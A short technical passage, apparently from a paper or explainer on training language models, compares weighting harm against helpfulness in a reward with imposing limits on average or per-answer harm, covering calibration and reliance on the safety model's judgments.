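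A limit on harm expresses what the developer cares about more directly than a weight does. Limiting average harm still produces a weighted sum, but the developer sets the weight by calibration and learns before deployment if the model cannot meet the limit. Calibration requires example prompts that resemble real use, and the developer has to repeat it when the users, the model or the reward changes. Limits on individual answers prevent helpfulness from compensating for a failed safety check, which no finite weight can guarantee when rewards have no upper bound. However, they also depend most heavily on the safety model correctly judging the particular answers that the rest of the system favours.
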